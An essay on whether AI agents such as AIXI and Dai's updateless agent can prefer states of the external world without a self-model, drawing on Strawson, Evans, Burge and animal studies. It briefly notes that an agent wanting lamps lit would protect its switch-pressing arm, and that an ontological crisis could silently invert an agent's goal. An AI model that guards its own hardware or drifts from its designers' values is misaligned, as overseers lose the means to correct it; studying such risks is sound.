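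Cole Wyeth has worked on giving AIXI other utility functions. In the discussion of his post *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, he calls AIXI's pursuit of reward "a product of its time". Wyeth and Hutter (2025) supply the mathematics for a much wider class of agents in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They cite Mennen and Hibbard as predecessors and say their work subsumes both.

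Wyeth and Hutter define utility functions over histories, not over programs or external states. In this respect, their approach is closer to Heinisch's first proposal than to Mennen's. The histories can be finite as well as infinite, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop predicting inputs at some point. When that happens, the probabilities of the possible next inputs add up to less than 1. Other researchers have interpreted the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, but Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next.

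Their first theorem shows that the probabilities AIXI assigns to the beginnings of histories fix a single probability distribution over complete histories, including those that end. An agent can then calculate the expected value of any suitable utility function. They also show that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that a long enough beginning of a history nearly settles its value. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets 0 if it never acts and 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t. It should act eventually, but whatever step it chooses, the next one would be better. Mennen had used almost the same example and imposed a similar condition on agents with infinite lifetimes.

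Two further theorems apply when missing probability is read as ignorance, meaning that the agent values a broken-off history by its worst possible continuation. First, if there are finitely many possible rewards, none negative and one of them 0, this gives the same values as standard AIXI. Second, if a program can approximate both the utilities and the environment's probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the value of the best policy from below. In the post *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

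How the end of the interaction is interpreted can change what an agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a one-half chance of ending. Rewards are weighted by a half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. Always choosing action 2 is worth 2/3 if rewards stop when the interaction ends. But if the end means only that the agent doesn't know what follows, always choosing action 2 is worth 4/3, because this environment has no reward of 0 and even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step.

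A utility function over histories can therefore make the end of all inputs good, bad or indifferent, but it can't by itself distinguish two worlds that produce the same history. If an agent presses a switch and its inputs end there, its history is the same whether or not the lamp comes on. Heinisch's conversion partly solves this, since the number it assigns to the history can reflect how likely the lamp is to be lit. In this sense, work on histories can subsume Mennen's. But the preference about the lamp then has to exist before the conversion, as a function over something other than histories.

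Mennen raised a related doubt when Heinisch restated his proposal using probability distributions in place of programs. A distribution may predict inputs perfectly without describing what produces them, in which case a utility function about a lamp would have nothing to evaluate. The hypotheses in Wyeth and Hutter's framework are such distributions. Their results show that a very broad class of Cartesian agents is mathematically sound, but the case that such an agent can want an external state still depends on Mennen's and Hibbard's work.

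### A utility for every program

Mennen's u must give a number to every program, although the programs share no vocabulary. This is the difficulty behind Yudkowsky's gliders. One reader observed that Mennen's construction deals with it by assuming the utility function already covers every computable way of describing the world. Wyeth doesn't claim to have removed the difficulty either. In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* he describes the main problem of building an AI that shares human values as "importing our values into its ontology", and in *AIXI with general utility functions* he doubts that a safe and useful utility function is easy to write down.

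A defender can reply that this is a problem for designers, and that not knowing how to write such a utility function doesn't show that an agent couldn't have one. The designer also needn't recognise lamps in every program, because u can be 0 for any program in which its recogniser finds no lamps.

That patch makes the function complete, but it can make the agent behave strangely. Suppose programs with 99 per cent of the weight describe the world in terms that the recogniser can't read. They all get 0 whatever the agent does, so its choice depends entirely on the remaining 1 per cent. If those programs describe a switch that turns the lamp off, the agent will leave the switch alone, even though it is almost certain that some other theory is true. Hibbard's agent handles the same situation better, since it can treat the lack of a match as a reason to go on learning.

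### When the agent changes its model

An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model with a better one, and its utility function may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may have no atoms in it. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids such crises because it maximizes a reward that is part of its input, and its possible inputs stay the same when its theories change. He still finds this approach unsatisfactory, since a designer cares about the environment and the reward is only a proxy for it.

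His method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one and then applies the old utility function, U. The translation, φ, can assign a new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state's value is the average of U over that distribution. De Blanc looks for φ together with a reverse translation, so that each model can simulate the other as closely as possible. For instance, one can predict the result of an action in the new model by translating the current state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. He scores each pair of translations by how far such predictions, and the predicted inputs, differ from the correct ones. A search program then looks for the pair with the smallest total difference.

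He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the second new square with the second old one, and the fourth new square with the third old one. The middle square corresponded to the second old square with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496. The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the new ones are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the agent still heads for the right end. If it had wanted to be on the second of the four squares, the new utilities would have been 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0.

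The corridor agent does not need a concept of itself, even though its goal concerns where it stands. Its calculation uses only numbered states, the effects of two actions on them, and the inputs those states produce. The calculation would be the same if the squares were floors and the agent were moving an empty lift by remote control.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, becomes impractical for large ones and assumes that the agent's sensors and actions never change. Because the translation depends on how states behave and ignores their labels, it can also fail for preferences about hidden things. If a lamp in a sealed room always stays lit or always stays unlit, and affects no input, its two states behave identically in the model. A translation that swaps them then scores as well as the correct one, so an agent that began by wanting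 the lamp lit could end up wanting it dark.

A self-model wouldn't tell the agent which states in its old model correspond to which states in the new one. It might help with a change of sensors, a problem de Blanc leaves to others. But the crisis arises for any agent that values something in a model it may have to replace, and de Blanc points out that people face such crises too.

### The agent's missing hardware

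Mennen changed what AIXI values but not its hypotheses, so his agent, like AIXI, has no hypothesis that contains the whole agent. It could therefore have a preference about every lamp in a building, but not about a world that fully includes its own reasoning.

In *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI*, Wyeth grants that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist and that this isn't a realistic model of a machine built inside our universe. He expects a small modification to be enough, and notes that people survived for thousands of years as dualists, with pain partly compensating for the mistake. He also thinks AIXI could learn something about its own body from tampering. If someone interferes with its machinery and its movements stop matching its choices, AIXI can learn that the environment affects how well those choices are carried out. An agent that wants lamps lit would then have a reason to protect the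 arm that presses the switches.

It is uncertain how small the modification can be. One option is to have the agent predict its own actions and inputs as a single sequence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses such an agent, Wyeth and Hutter's Joint AIXI, and reports that they introduced it to illustrate failures. For example, it fails to learn some sequences that an adversary chooses.

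These failures affect how well the agent pursues its goals more than which goals it can have. A man who knows nothing about his heart disease may still want his garden to flourish after his death, though he will plan for it badly. For the missing hardware to be an objection to all preferences about the world, a critic would have to show that a model that omits the agent can't represent anything else either.

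### Worlds more complex than any hypothesis

The reader who commented on the range of Mennen's utility function also thought the proposal would work if AIXI's mathematics were literally true, with the agent running on an impossibly powerful computer and the environment on an ordinary one. But a real agent is likely to live in a world at least as complex as itself. In that case, none of its hypotheses simulates the true state of the world, so the utility function evaluates only approximations. The agent selected these because they predict its inputs, and they may be inaccurate about the things it values.

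For example, suppose an agent wants as many of a thousand lamps lit as possible, and its camera faces only one of them. A short program might predict the camera's pictures very well while treating the other 999 lamps as a single lamp, or leaving them out. The agent's predictions would lose almost no accuracy, but u would count the wrong number of lamps.

AIXI's defenders point out that some of its hypotheses are probabilistic, so it can treat whatever is too complicated to simulate as uncertain. This protects its predictions of inputs, but it doesn't ensure that the uncertain part of the model still contains lamps. A defender could add the assumption that similar models always receive similar utilities. The reader anticipated this and answered that the assumption itself needs an argument, because models that predict similar inputs can contain very different things.

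This objection narrows the gap between Mennen's agent and AIXI more than any other, because it implies that inputs indirectly determine which worlds the utility function evaluates. But it applies equally to an agent with a self-model, which would also have to approximate itself, another complicated object. It also applies to people, whose picture of the world is much simpler than the world. It is therefore better taken as a warning that an agent may want a lamp lit and be badly wrong about which lamps exist.

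## The view that thinking of an objective world requires placing oneself in it

An agent can be wrong about which lamps exist only if something in its model represents a lamp that exists whether or not the camera shows it. Mennen and Hibbard assume that a good enough model will contain such a representation. P. F. Strawson and Gareth Evans, working in a philosophical tradition that goes back to Immanuel Kant, thought that a thinker can conceive of things as existing unperceived only if it can also conceive of its own position among them. If they are right, an agent with no representation of itself can't have preferences about a lamp, because it can't think of a lamp as anything more than a pattern in what it perceives.

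### Strawson's world of sounds

In the second chapter of *Individuals* (1959), Strawson imagined a being whose experience consists entirely of sounds, and asked whether it could have the idea of things that exist independently of it. Evans later named this being Hero. Strawson chose sound because he took hearing, considered by itself, to have no spatial character. One note can be louder or higher than another without seeming to be anywhere. People usually hear a knock as coming from somewhere, but *Restricted Auditory Aspatialism* argues that nobody has ruled out kinds of hearing that lack any sense of place. Much like AIXI, Hero receives a stream of inputs and has to work out what, if anything, lies behind it.

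Hero can easily tell sounds apart. If a C sharp sounds, stops and sounds again, there have been two notes of the same type, and if it never stops there has been one. Mandik reconstructs the next, harder steps in *Objectivity Without Space*. A thing that can exist unheard could be heard, go unheard for a while and then be heard again. Hero must therefore be able to reidentify a sound, which means recognising it as the same one as before and not just another like it. Hero has no use for this distinction in a bare sequence of notes.

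Hero also needs some idea of why a sound went unheard. The ordinary explanation is that the thing was somewhere else. For example, Dainton says in *Life without Space* that he can't see his kitchen table because he is in another room. Strawson considered another explanation, that the hearer's senses had failed, but rejected it because Hero couldn't tell this from the world fading.

Strawson gave Hero a substitute for place, a continuous "master-sound" whose pitch rises and falls. The other sounds vary with it, much as a faulty radio's whistle and its programmes change together when someone turns the tuning knob. In Dainton's version, "Hey Jude" is loudest when the master-sound is at one particular pitch, fades as the pitch moves away in either direction, and swells again as it returns. Hero can now explain the silence in between, because the song kept playing at its own pitch while Hero was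 at another. Hero can also tell one performance from two. If the song returns when the pitch comes back to where the song was, it is the same performance, but if the pitch keeps moving in one direction and the song swells up again further along, it is a second one.

Dainton takes Strawson to conclude that a being without space could legitimately believe in mind-independent things, while Mandik takes him to deny this. The two readings are similar, since the master-sound gives Hero, the being in Strawson's purely auditory world, an analogue of space. They differ only on whether that analogue counts as space.

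Mandik thinks even an analogue is more than Hero needs. A flash of lightning can occur unseen, although nobody can see the same flash twice, so a thing can be independent of perceivers without being reidentifiable. He also replaces the master-sound with three background noises, a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby, which are in no particular order, so nothing in the arrangement resembles a distance. Hero could still count a piece of music heard twice over the crying as one performance, and the same piece heard over the washing machine as another.

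These objections weaken the claim about space more than any claim about the self. Even in Mandik's version, Hero has to keep track of which noise is playing now, which is the closest thing to a position in a world of sounds. It is less clear whether Hero must also think of something as occupying that position. Strawson considered giving each inhabitant a voice and a master-sound with its own timbre, so that two hearers would be in the same place when their pitches matched. He dropped the idea, partly because he found it tedious. In the simpler version, Hero has no body, and Hero's location is just the current pitch.

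### Evans's two-part explanation

"Things Without the Mind" (1980), by Strawson's student Evans, replies to Strawson's chapter on sounds. Two of its arguments are about space. The first is that an objective world contains many things at once, and Hero's experience could never supply the idea of things existing simultaneously. Mandik answers that a Hero who had often heard a honk and a ding separately could reasonably interpret a new, blended sound as a honk and a ding together. The second argument is that redness is a disposition to look red, and one can suppose it persists in the dark only by supposing that something spatial underlies it. Mandik replies that a chair can stay as someone saw it when nobody is looking, just as a chair described as Swiss stays Swiss when the speaker falls silent. Even if both arguments succeeded, they would show only that an agent must represent space.

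His argument about the self is clearest in *The Varieties of Reference*, which appeared in 1982, after his death. He holds that anyone with the idea of an objective spatial world must be able to think of a perception as due jointly to how things are and to where the perceiver is. Suppose a walker sees a lit lamp and, a moment later, sees only darkness. The lamp may have gone out, or the walker may have turned a corner. If x is what the walker sees, s is the state of the lamp and p is the walker's position, then

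x = f(s, p)

A thinker who left out p would have only x = f(s), so it would have to attribute every change in what it saw to a change in the lamp. It could never suppose that the lamp was still lit but out of view.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evans on First-Person Thought*, Evans also argued for the reverse dependence, that thinking of oneself necessarily involves grasping that one is an object among many in an objective world. *Self, world and space* (2000) develops an account in this tradition of how brains come to represent themselves as subjects in such a world. Both accounts are compatible with an agent that never thinks of itself, because they explain a kind of thought that such an agent doesn't have. The relevant question for such an agent is whether representing a world involves representing itself.

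Strawson and Evans wrote about thought and not about wanting. Extended to preferences, their argument would go like this:

1. An agent can want a lamp to be lit, as distinct from wanting certain inputs, only if it can represent the lamp as existing unperceived.
2. It can represent the lamp as existing unperceived only if it can explain why it perceives the lamp at some times and not at others.
3. Any such explanation must refer both to how things are and to where the perceiver is.
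4. To refer to where the perceiver is, the agent must represent itself as one thing among others in the world.
5. So an agent that doesn't represent itself as one thing among others can't want a lamp to be lit.

Mennen's agent is a good test of this argument because none of its programs has to mark anything as the agent. A follower of Evans would say that the programs are about lamps only to an outsider who interprets them that way.

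The requirement that the explanation refer to a position is too narrow. In the lamp example, the agent can explain that it isn't seeing the lamp because the photograph is over the lens, and nothing has to move. Strawson's reason for setting aside failures of the senses also looks weak. If the song fades while the master-sound stays just as loud, Hero has some reason to think that the song has changed. If everything fades together, Hero has some reason to suspect its hearing. Neither conclusion is certain, but an explanation that refers to position can be wrong too.

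Mandik gives another counterexample to the idea that unperceived things must be elsewhere. He can conceive of himself lying unconscious in a dark cellar, unperceived by anyone, though he is never anywhere other than where he is. The example works against Strawson, but an agent with no concept of itself could not use it.

If the condition of the sensors can replace a position, a sensor model may be enough, since it needn't represent the camera as the agent's own. It can treat the direction the camera faces as another fact about the world, so p in the formula becomes part of s.

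### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge objects to the requirement that the agent have an explanation at all. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), he argues that Strawson, Evans and many others confused representing things that are in fact independent of the perceiver with representing what makes them independent. An animal can see a rock as having a certain size and distance without any idea of itself, of perception, or of the rock existing whether or not it is perceived. Burge thinks that vision scientists attribute perceptions of things out in the world, rather than of stimulation at the sense organs, to quite simple animals, including some insects and spiders.

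His main evidence is perceptual constancy, the capacity to perceive a feature as the same while the stimulation it causes varies. Size constancy is a familiar case. An object of height h at distance d takes up an angle θ in the visual field, which for small angles is roughly h / d radians. A lamp 30 centimetres tall at 1 metre and a lamp 60 centimetres tall at 2 metres both take up about 0.3 radians, or 17 degrees, so they cast images of the same height on the retina.

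To tell the lamps apart, a visual system needs information about distance. In people, one cue is how far the eyes turn inwards to fix on an object. If the eyes are a distance b apart, the angle γ between their lines of sight is roughly b / d. Putting the two relations together gives

h = θ × d = b × θ / γ

With eyes 6 centimetres apart, the near lamp produces an angle γ of 0.06 radians, so h = 6 × 0.3 / 0.06 = 30 centimetres. The far lamp produces an angle of 0.03 radians, so h is 60 centimetres. As someone walks towards either lamp, θ and γ grow in proportion, so the calculated height stays the same. Real visual systems are less exact than this and combine several cues, which differ between animals.

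The calculation separates the part of the stimulation due to the lamp from the part due to the viewer's distance. A thermostat doesn't do this, so a nearby candle can make it respond as if the whole room were warm.

Evans was therefore right that what a perceiver receives depends on both the world and the perceiver's situation. Burge can accept this, because the visual system can allow for both factors without the animal thinking about either. The distance between the eyes is a fixed number in the formula. The system has to be tuned to that number, but it doesn't have to represent the eyes as belonging to anyone.

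Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, replies that Burge has misread Evans in several places. Burge objects that Evans requires thinkers to perform overly intellectual tasks, and Grush answers that Evans assigned those tasks only to theorists describing the thinkers. This makes Evans's view more plausible, but if the same defence covers the two-part explanation, it would weaken the argument about preferences. An outside theorist can state where the camera is and why it doesn't show the lamp, and can do so for Mennen's agent as easily as for a person.

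Grush also defends what Evans called Russell's Principle, that to think about a particular object one must be able to distinguish it from everything else. Evans allowed that a thinker could do this by perceiving the object and being able to locate it, by being able to recognise it, or by knowing a description that fits only that object. An agent without self-location could use a description such as "the only lamp in the sealed room", but it would have trouble telling apart two identical lamps in a symmetrical room. A person could call one of them the lamp on the left. *Subjectivity, Objectivity and Frames of Reference in Evans's Theory of Thought* points out, however, that left and right depend on a subject's perspective and have no place in a wholly objective picture of the world. An agent without self-location could still want one of the lamps, or both, to be lit.

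### A "here" without an "I"

Even if an agent does need to represent the position from which it perceives, it might not need to represent itself. In *The Mirror of the World* (2014), Christopher Peacocke describes a subject whose perceptions present things as lying in various directions and at various distances from *here*, though none of its states represents the subject. "Here" refers to the place from which the subject perceives, but the subject doesn't have to think of it as "the place where I am". Peacocke contrasts this subject with more sophisticated ones that also represent themselves as having locations and other properties.

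If Peacocke's subject is possible, representing a position doesn't require representing oneself as a thing at that position. The simple version of Strawson's world has the same structure, with a current pitch and nothing that occupies it. In *Objects and Objectivity*, Campbell argues that one can identify places without identifying objects. He rejects what he describes as a widely held view, that places are all alike and so a thinker can pick them out only by the things in them. If he is right, a subject could pick out *here* without first picking out its own body.

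A defender of Evans could argue that this "here" is really an "I", since it serves to organise what the subject does. In *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999) examine what action adds, and their answer only partly supports this defence.

They distinguish *cued* representations, which something in the present situation prompts, from *detached* ones, which don't depend on that situation. A chicken that sees a silhouette overhead and takes it for a hawk has a cued representation. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to find a twig, strip its leaves and make a fishing stick has a detached one, because the stick doesn't exist yet. Wanting an unlit lamp to be lit seems to require a detached representation, since the lit state doesn't exist yet either.

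Brinck and Gärdenfors argue that detached representations alone don't lead to action. Liz Taylor may know that Liz Taylor is due at the dentist at noon on 1 April, but she won't keep the appointment unless she also knows who she is and what day it is. Similarly, a rat with a mental map of a maze can't plan a route to the food unless the map shows where the rat is now. Brinck and Gärdenfors call these further representations *indexical*, because what they pick out depends on who has them, where and when. Whether every action needs such a representation, or a first-person thought, is a further question.

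A rat that can locate itself on its mental map doesn't thereby conceive of itself as an object among others. Brinck and Gärdenfors say it needn't be able to imagine being anywhere else, or to wish it were at the next junction. They cite an experiment in which Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder sat children in front of three model mountains, put a doll on another side of the table, and asked the children to draw what the doll would see from there. Younger children drew their own view wherever the doll was. They had a point of view but couldn't yet detach it from themselves and treat it as one of many. Later researchers have found this ability at earlier ages than Piaget did, but children still have a point of view before they develop the ability.

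Brinck and Gärdenfors disagree with Peacocke to some extent, because they think having a point of view requires distinguishing oneself from the rest of the world. They also think some plans require a fuller self-representation. A footballer who plans for the whole team has to see himself as one player among eleven, and someone who stores food for tomorrow has to represent a hunger she doesn't yet feel. In 1999 they saw no evidence that any animal except humans could represent future hunger. Wanting a lamp lit is not much like either case, because it doesn't concern the agent's future needs or its place in a team. If the agent's model connects an output directly to the switch, the agent doesn't need a route across the room either.

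### What animals want

Animals offer a way to test these ideas, since many have preferences of some kind and few show any sign of thinking about themselves. But it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether those preferences concern the external world. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs and their eggs, yet they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. The laying slug releases a hormone that stops its mouth from moving, so this behaviour doesn't show that it wants its offspring to survive.

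Spurrett, who gives the example in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, doesn't count the slug's restraint as even a preference. He defines a preference as a state that ranks an animal's available actions, given what the animal currently detects in its surroundings and in itself. He argues that such states could have evolved before anything like belief. Animals use the same limbs for many purposes, and a dog can't walk and scratch at the same time, so its nervous system has to select one. Selecting actions by their expected value would be efficient. Neuroscientists have found something similar in circuits that direct the eyes, where activity tracks the learned value of the possible targets.

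Spurrett's main evidence that such rankings can work without beliefs is model-free reinforcement learning. In this family of methods, a program learns which action is best in each situation but doesn't learn how its actions change the situation. In a simple case, where each action brings its reward at once, the program stores a value for each action and adjusts it after every reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

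The number α sets how fast the program learns. If pressing a lever has a value of 0.5, the reward is 1, and α is 0.1, the new value is 0.55. After enough trials, the program will usually choose the better action, though it has stored nothing about what the lever produces.

Spurrett admits that some programs of this type are given much of their knowledge. A chess program, for instance, usually receives the exact position and doesn't have to distinguish a bishop from a pawn by sight. He also denies that detecting one's current situation is already a kind of belief, because a belief-like state must be usable when whatever triggers it is absent, and calling every detection a belief would make the notion trivial. He presents his account as a way minds could have evolved, and doesn't claim that they did evolve this way.

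Such an agent has no concept of itself, but its preferences aren't about the external world either. They rank actions, and the agent doesn't represent the lamp or the food that the actions bring about. Spurrett's argument therefore supports preferences without a world model, which is different from preferences about a world that the agent models without including itself.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published an experiment that helps to distinguish the two in rats. Using ordinary pellets and sugar pellets, they trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind and gave them the other for free. Then, without letting the rats press the lever, they paired one food with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Some rats came to dislike the food they had worked for, and others the free food. Finally, the experimenters gave the rats access to the lever again but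 supplied no food.

Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Illness can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Nor could the rats have learned during the test that pressing now had an unpleasant result, because it produced nothing. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food. A program that stored only a value for pressing would have kept pressing as before, because nothing had happened to change that value. After long training, rats often behave like such a program too, and keep pressing for a food they no longer want.

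So the rats in this experiment seem to have represented the outcome of pressing the lever while that outcome was absent, and we can explain this without assuming that they conceived of themselves as objects. The experiment doesn't show whether they wanted the food or only its taste. Illness after eating turns a rat against the flavour of what it ate, and each food here had its own flavour, so a rat would have behaved the same way in either case. An experimenter would have to separate the two, perhaps by giving rats a choice between a lever that delivers flavour without nourishment and one that delivers nourishment without flavour. Even a rat that chose nourishment might want only to stop feeling hungry, which is an internal state.

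Burge's work supplies part of what the experiment lacks, because if rats perceive pellets as objects with sizes and locations, they can represent pellets and not just flavours, and a preference could be about the pellets. But, as with AIXI, being able to represent something doesn't show that the agent wants it.

### If the claim is only about concepts

Strawson asked what Hero's conceptual scheme could contain, and Evans was writing about thinkers who have the idea of an objective world. If their claim is only about such thinkers, size constancy and lever-pressing rats are not counterexamples. A visual system can represent a lamp that is independent of it without anyone thinking that the lamp is independent. Thinking that plausibly requires distinguishing the lamp from one's perceptions of it and understanding that those perceptions depend on one's own situation.

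On Mandik's account of objectivity, this limited claim might not affect most preferences. He contrasts his account with Thomas Nagel's view that thinkers become more objective by stepping back from their view of the world and forming a new conception that includes that view. For Mandik, a belief is objective if it attributes a property that things can have without anyone representing them as having it. Being made of titanium is such a property, but being disgusting isn't. Giving off light is also such a property, so a thinker can have an objective belief that a lamp is lit without having the concept of a belief, or of itself. The same should go for a preference that the lamp be lit, since it is about the same state of affairs.

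Other preferences do involve the distinction between the world and one's perceptions of it. Alice, who refuses to enter a perfect simulation, might refuse only because she wants to help people outside it, which is a preference like the one about the lamp. But she might also want her own experiences to be of real things. She can't want that without representing her experiences as hers, so Evans's requirement would apply to her.

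## The view that an agent need only refer to its own program

Evans required a thinker to conceive of itself as one object among others. Some researchers who study agents that are part of the world they model require much less. Their agents must be able to refer to the program they run and work out what would follow if it gave one output rather than another, but they need no idea of a body or a point of view. These theories suggest that an agent without such a reference couldn't want a lamp to be lit, because they use the reference to connect what an agent values with what it does. None of the researchers argues for that claim, however.

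### Induction and interaction from the inside

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes how two problems change when an agent is part of its own environment. The induction problem becomes inferring from inputs a universe that contains and computes the agent. The interaction problem becomes learning to achieve goals within that universe. Solomonoff and Hutter had found idealised solutions to both problems for an agent outside its environment.

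Once the agent is part of its environment, even stating the problems precisely is hard. Most computable environments don't contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent against all of them. Testing it only against those that do requires defining what it means for an environment to contain a program, and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been difficult to formalise. Limiting the hypotheses, as AIXItl does, doesn't help. AIXItl takes more steps per turn than any environment it considers, so it would assign its own existence a probability of zero.

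Soares illustrates the interaction problem with a game called Heating Up. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box also contains a thermometer, and the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Hutter's framework can't represent this game because its environment responds only to the agent's actions, while the environment in Heating Up also responds to the computing the agent does before it acts.

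The game also raises the question of what the agent could have done. AIXI can feed each possible action into a simulated environment and see what follows. But if the agent is a deterministic part of a deterministic environment, it will output one particular action, and it isn't clear what it means to ask what would happen if it output a different one.

Soares treats the choice of goals separately. If a designer wants diamonds, someone has to identify the diamonds in whatever model the agent learns, which is the difficulty behind Yudkowsky's gliders. Soares can state this problem even for an agent that stands outside its world, so identifying the diamonds in a model is a different task from identifying the agent in it.

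A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, jimrandomh, thought that the problem of self-modelling disappears if an agent's utility function covers a world model, because the agent can find itself in that model. Only the hard problem of defining the right utility function remains. On this view, an agent whose utility function covers only a sensory channel fails from the start, because the function will either be wrong or need another system of induction hidden inside it.

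Mennen and Hibbard would agree about sensory channels. The claim that the agent can find itself is less secure, because the agent must know what to look for. Its model may contain thousands of computers, and a utility function that counts lamps doesn't specify which one is the agent. The agent could look for the program it runs.

### Choosing what a program outputs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai built what was later called updateless decision theory around this kind of reference. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Updateless decision theory*, the theory is meant to treat the agent as part of the world in which it decides. Causal decision theory, the most common theory, leaves the agent out of the world model and treats its choice as uncaused.

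Dai imagines an algorithm that has access to its own source code, S, and to a string X containing all its memories and inputs, and that must choose an output Y. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y, and what that program does next may depend on Y. The same is true of programs that call an equivalent subroutine instead of S, since that subroutine must give the same output.

Dai then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent has a list of programs P₁, P₂, … that the universe might be. An *execution history* is a record of everything one of these programs does when it runs. The utility function U assigns a number to each combination E of execution histories, one for each program. For each possible output Y, the agent estimates the probability P_Y(E) that E would occur if S returned Y on X. It then returns the Y with the highest value of

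Σ(E) P_Y(E) × U(E)

Like Mennen's utility function, U can depend on anything that happens in a world program, even if the agent never receives it as input. The two theories differ in how the agent's choice enters the calculation. Mennen's programs receive actions from outside, but Dai's receive nothing from outside, so the agent has to find where they call S.

One of Dai's examples, counterfactual mugging, shows how little the agent's inputs restrict what it cares about. The agent starts with $100, and a perfect predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If S is a program that pays, the agent ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. If S refuses, the agent ends up with $100 either way. So Dai's agent pays even when its input shows that the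 coin landed heads and it will get nothing back, because it still cares about the history in which the coin landed tails.

Dai left two large problems open. The agent can't run every program on its list, so it needs a "mathematical intuition" that assigns probabilities to claims about what programs do. Someone also has to translate preferences about the physical universe faithfully into preferences about execution histories.

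### A program that contains its own text

Quining gives S access to its own text, and the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, shows that this is always possible. The theorem concerns any computable procedure f that takes a program text and an input. For every such f there is a program p that satisfies

p(x) = f(p, x)

for all inputs x. In other words, p does with its own text whatever f does with a text.

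The proof is short. If e is the text of a program that takes two inputs, let e[e] be the program that results from fixing the first input as e itself. Let d be a program that takes a text e and an input x and computes f(e[e], x). Now let p be d[d]. Then

p(x) = d(d, x) = f(d[d], x) = f(p, x)

Suppose f counts the letters in a text and ignores x. The theorem then gives a program that prints the number of letters in its own text. This program processes its own text exactly as it would process any other text, and it would count as having a concept of itself only under a very permissive theory of concepts.

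The text belongs to p because of how the construction works, and p doesn't have to represent this fact. Similarly, Dai's agent works out the best output for S on X and returns it. The agent has reasoned about the right program because it does run S. If an engineer had mistakenly given it the text of another program, it would have worked out the best output for that program and returned it just as confidently.

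Demski and Garrabrant hold that embedded agents must reason about themselves as physical systems, made of parts that can change and work against one another. Requiring an agent only to refer to its own program is much weaker, because an agent could know its source code perfectly without knowing that it runs on a machine.

### Two copies and two lamps

Suppose a building has two rooms, each with a lamp, a switch and a machine that runs S. Both machines receive the input *dark*, and each can output *press* or *wait*. Pressing a switch lights the lamp in that room. A world program W describes the building and calls S twice, and the utility function counts the lit lamps in W's execution history.

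An agent that can refer to its own program looks through W for calls to S with the input *dark* and finds two. Two lamps light up if S returns *press* and none do if it returns *wait*, so the agent presses.

An agent that does not refer to its own program might instead have a model in which its action controls one switch and some other machine controls the other. If it gives probability p to the other machine pressing, then pressing is worth 1 + p and waiting is worth p, so this agent also presses. It thinks its choice affects one lamp when it really affects two, but it has the same preference as the other agent and takes the same action.

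The two agents can act differently if the wiring changes. Suppose the lamps light up only if both switches are pressed, and a night light in the corridor, which also counts as a lamp, stays on only if neither is.

| Wiring | Output | Value without own-program reference | Value with own-program reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | press | 1 + p | 2 |
| Separate | wait | p | 0 |
| Joint | press | 2p | 2 |
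| Joint | wait | 1 − p | 1 |

With the joint wiring, the agent without own-program reference waits whenever p is less than 1/3. For example, if p is 0.2, pressing is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.8. The other machine runs the same program on the same input, so it waits too, and the building ends up with one lit lamp when it could have had two.

This agent wrongly believes that the other machine chooses independently. It could correct that belief without referring to its own program. If it had watched the two machines do the same thing every day for a year, it might expect the other to press whenever it did, and pressing would then be worth 2 and waiting 1. A causal decision theorist would object that the choices are correlated but the agent's doesn't cause the other machine's. An agent that can refer to its own program, however, needs no record of past behaviour, because it can work out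 from W that both machines will do the same thing. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky similarly advises choosing as though one controlled the output of an abstract computation, in this case the one both machines carry out.

Coordination is harder if the machines receive different inputs, such as *left room* and *right room*, and the best result requires one to press and the other to wait. Dai's original agent considers one input at a time and may fail to split the roles. He later revised the theory so that the agent chooses its outputs for all possible inputs together. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formally states both versions.

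### How a universe runs a program

W contains two labelled calls to S, but nothing in a physical universe is labelled as a call to S. To apply Dai's idea to a physical universe, we need to define what it means for a universe to run a program. Kosoy and Appel propose a definition in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* and build a theory of agents on it.

"Infra-Bayesian" in the name refers to how these agents handle uncertainty. They use a set of probability distributions, rather than a Bayesian agent's single one, and judge each course of action by its worst expected result across the set. This suits an agent inside its world, because it can't simulate a universe that contains it and so can't count on having the exact truth among its hypotheses.

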